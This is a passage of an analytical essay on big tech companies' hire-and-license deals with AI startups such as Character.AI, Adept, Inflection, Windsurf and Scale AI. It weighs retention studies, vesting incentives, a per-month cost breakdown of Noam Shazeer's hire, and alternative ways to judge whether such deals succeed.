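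Akinci's 2025 master's thesis, *Big Technology Acquisitions & Acqui-hire*, covers the founders of about 300 startups that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2021. About 20 percent of the founders never worked for the buyer or left almost at once. About 68 percent were still there after two years and 45 percent after four. The rates for the five buyers were too similar to rank them with confidence. Akinci collected the career data by hand from LinkedIn and similar sources and had no comparison group of ordinary hires, so these figures are less reliable than Kim's.

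As a benchmark, about 85 percent of the founders in the thesis who stayed past the very beginning were still there after two years. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hired 12 founders in the four deals of 2024, and at least five left within two years, so at most 58 percent stayed. That is clearly worse, but four of those five came from Adept, and one unhappy team can change the average a lot when there are only 12 founders.

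*Acqui-hires* (Karim, Boyacıoğlu and Özdemir, 2023) gives a reason why some teams do worse. It found that founders tend to leave early when the buyer absorbs the team in a way that does not suit what the team knows. In particular, a team with disruptive know-how should stay together inside one of the buyer's business units. This does not obviously explain the Adept departures, because Amazon kept most of that team under its own leader.

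### What carries over to hire-and-license deals

No study appears to have followed people hired in AI hire-and-license deals and compared them with ordinary hires. Hutchinson analyzes the contracts and payouts, not careers. S&P Global (2025) found that Inflection shrank from about 75 employees to just over 20 in the months after the Microsoft deal, but that does not show how many of the people who moved are still at Microsoft.

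Kim's explanation should apply less to these deals, because every engineer received a job offer and could refuse it. If a lack of choice were the only problem, the hired engineers would stay about as long as ordinary recruits. But their choice was limited, since an Adept engineer had little time to decide between joining Amazon and staying at a startup that was losing its chief executive and most of its researchers. A reasonable guess is therefore that retention would fall between that of Kim's two groups.

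A lack of choice explains even less about the founders, who negotiated the deals and picked the buyer. Stuart's reasons fit them better, because they had already left large companies to start their own, and some were rich enough not to need the job.

The size of the difference may not apply to the AI teams hired in 2024. The acquired workers in Kim's study earned $77,000 a year on average, and the last acquisition was in 2011. An AI researcher with a pay package worth millions has far more to lose by leaving early but also gets much better offers from rivals.

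### Why an exit after two years is weak evidence of failure

Share awards give people less reason to stay as the shares vest. Kim notes that new contracts for acquired staff typically vest over three to four years. If the shares vest evenly over four years, a founder who leaves after 22 months has already earned almost half of them, so a rival has far fewer unvested shares to replace. The resignation then shows that the founder had a better offer, but not that the work was going badly.

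AI researchers also often change jobs when no deal is involved. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that 80 percent of Anthropic's employees were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta, according to Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025). Amazon seems to have kept roughly 62 percent of the Adept team for two years, close to Meta's figure for all its hires. Citing the same SignalFire report, Fortune (2025) said DeepMind engineers were almost 11 times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for DeepMind.

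Google's position has since become harder. DeepMind hired about 12 people in research and advanced engineering for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the data company Zeki in Fortune (2026). The ratio can also fall when hiring slows, so this does not prove that departures rose sixfold. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that in the week Noam Shazeer announced his move to OpenAI, John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, said he was leaving Google for Anthropic. Google had not hired Jumper through a deal like the one with Character.AI.

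Work done before someone leaves also counts toward the value of a deal. David Luan's team had made Nova Act generally available before he left Amazon, and the colleagues who stayed had learned its training methods. A founder's departure is a bigger loss when the buyer was paying for years of leadership or for future ideas, as Google probably was.

Judging a deal after two years can be misleading even if everyone stays. In June 2026, Siegler wrote that Microsoft had become more independent in AI since the Inflection deal but was not necessarily better off. Four months later, Mustafa Suleyman's group finished the first stage of training MAI-Base-2, the group's best evidence so far that the deal was worthwhile.

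### What did Shazeer's 22 months cost?

Siegler criticises the Character.AI deal by attributing the whole $2.7 billion to Shazeer's 22 months at Google, or about $123 million a month. But Google also got a licence and hired about 29 other people, and part of the money went to investors.

Google's licence to Character.AI's technology was probably worth little. Hutchinson cites a Wall Street Journal report that people working on AI at Google did not know what the company would do with the technology. Two years later, Disney agreed to pay $20 million for some of Character.AI's assets. The deals covered different things, so that price is only a rough guide to the licence's value. For the other 29 hires, $10 million each is in line with the three other deals of 2024. Hutchinson also cites an estimate that Character.AI's investors received 2.5 times their money, which would be $375 million on the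 $150 million they invested in 2023.

| What the sum includes | Amount | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Google paid | $2,700 million | $123 million |
| Without the licence | $2,680 million | $122 million |
| Also without the 29 other hires | $2,390 million | $109 million |
| Also without the investors' share | $2,015 million | $92 million |

The last step is debatable. If Google could not have hired Shazeer without paying the investors, their $375 million was part of the cost of hiring him, and $109 million a month is the better figure. But the remaining $2 billion also includes payments for shares held by Daniel De Freitas and other employees, and whatever money stayed with the company. If Shazeer himself received, say, $500 million for his shares, he earned about $23 million a month from the deal, though that measures his gain rather than Google's spending.

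Dividing by 22 months also assumes that his work became worthless the day he left. If Google benefits from it for 36 months, the $2,015 million comes to $56 million a month. His salary and any new share awards at Google would raise that figure, but they are not public.

Even $92 million a month could be a good price. If Google spent $2 billion a month developing and running Gemini, Shazeer would have earned back that cost by making the work 4.6 percent more efficient. The price doesn't show whether he did, so judging the deal requires evidence about his output.

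### Four measures of success

Amazon could compare the Adept team's retention with that of researchers of similar rank whom it recruited in the summer of 2024. Without such a comparison, a 62 percent retention rate is hard to interpret. The rate also depends on how retention is defined. Kim's measure counts both Luan and Shazeer as retained in year two because they still earned wages in 2026 from the companies that hired them, while SignalFire's counts both as having left.

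**Output** is what the team added beyond what the buyer would have produced without it. Retention is useful mainly because it makes more output possible. A team that stays for four years and produces nothing is a worse result than one that builds an important model and leaves after two. Akinci found that founders stayed about equally long whether or not the buyer discontinued their product, so retention is a poor guide to what happened to the startup's technology.

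A deal should be compared with the buyer's alternatives, such as recruiting people one by one, buying a whole company or using another developer's models. Suppose a deal costs $700 million, including pay, and produces work worth $900 million, for a gain of $200 million. If ordinary recruits would have cost $300 million and produced work worth $600 million, the buyer would have gained $300 million by recruiting them instead. Outsiders often don't know how much a deal cost. LeadDev gives $330 million for the Adept deal, while the sums that Adept and its investors reportedly received add up to about $440 million.

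A company may buy a team partly to keep it from a rival. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023), a theoretical paper, models two rivals that could each buy the same startup. Suppose the team is worth $200 million to one of them but costs $300 million. Buying it would lose that company $100 million, but if losing the team to its rival would reduce its profit by $150 million, it is still better off buying. The team may then end up at the company where it is less useful.

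*Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, by Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, describes another possible motive, which is to reduce competition for specialized staff. A buyer that shuts down a startup may be able to pay those specialists less. This motive seems less important for AI researchers, at least the famous ones, since several large companies compete to hire them. Analysis Group also lists worker mobility among the factors that limit the harm from such deals.

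Retention matters more directly when a buyer wants to keep talent from rivals than when it wants the team's output. A model remains useful after the person who trained it leaves, but the buyer keeps a researcher from rivals only until he or she resigns, as Shazeer did. People who leave can also become rivals themselves. Kim (2018), in *Hiring through Startup Acquisitions*, found that acquired workers were more likely to start companies after leaving, and that many of these companies appeared to threaten the buyer.

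### Were the 2024 deals typical?

In July 2025, Google paid $2.4 billion to hire the leaders of the coding startup Windsurf and license its technology, according to Founder Collective. OpenAI had been trying to buy Windsurf, so the deal also kept the team from a rival. If Google hired 40 people, it paid $60 million per person, far more than Amazon or Microsoft paid in 2024 but less than Google paid for the Character.AI team.

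In November 2025, four months after the Windsurf deal, Google released a coding tool called Antigravity, introduced by Windsurf's former chief executive, Varun Mohan. Amazon took nine months after its deal to release a preview of Nova Act. Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf, including its product and remaining staff, within days of the Google deal. None of the four startups from 2024 was sold that quickly.

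Meta's deal with Scale AI, which supplies labeled data for training models, was different because Meta bought part of the company. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake, which valued Scale at $29 billion, according to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025). The shares carry no voting rights, LeadDev reports. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Hutchinson considers this structure better for investors, because Meta also gains if the remaining company does well.

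The stake makes it harder to work out what Meta paid for the people. If it were still worth $14.3 billion, Wang and his colleagues would have cost Meta almost nothing beyond their pay. If its value had fallen to $10 billion, they would have cost $4.3 billion more. A fall is plausible because Scale's customers included Meta's competitors, and Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their work with it after the deal. Scale laid off about 14 percent of its employees a month later. The Federation of American Scientists warns that hire-and-license deals can destabilize important relationships between companies in this way.

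Both deals are still too recent for a fair comparison of retention. In early December 2026, the Windsurf hires had been at Google for about 17 months and Wang had been at Meta for about 18. After that long in their own jobs, Luan was still at Amazon and Shazeer was still at Google.
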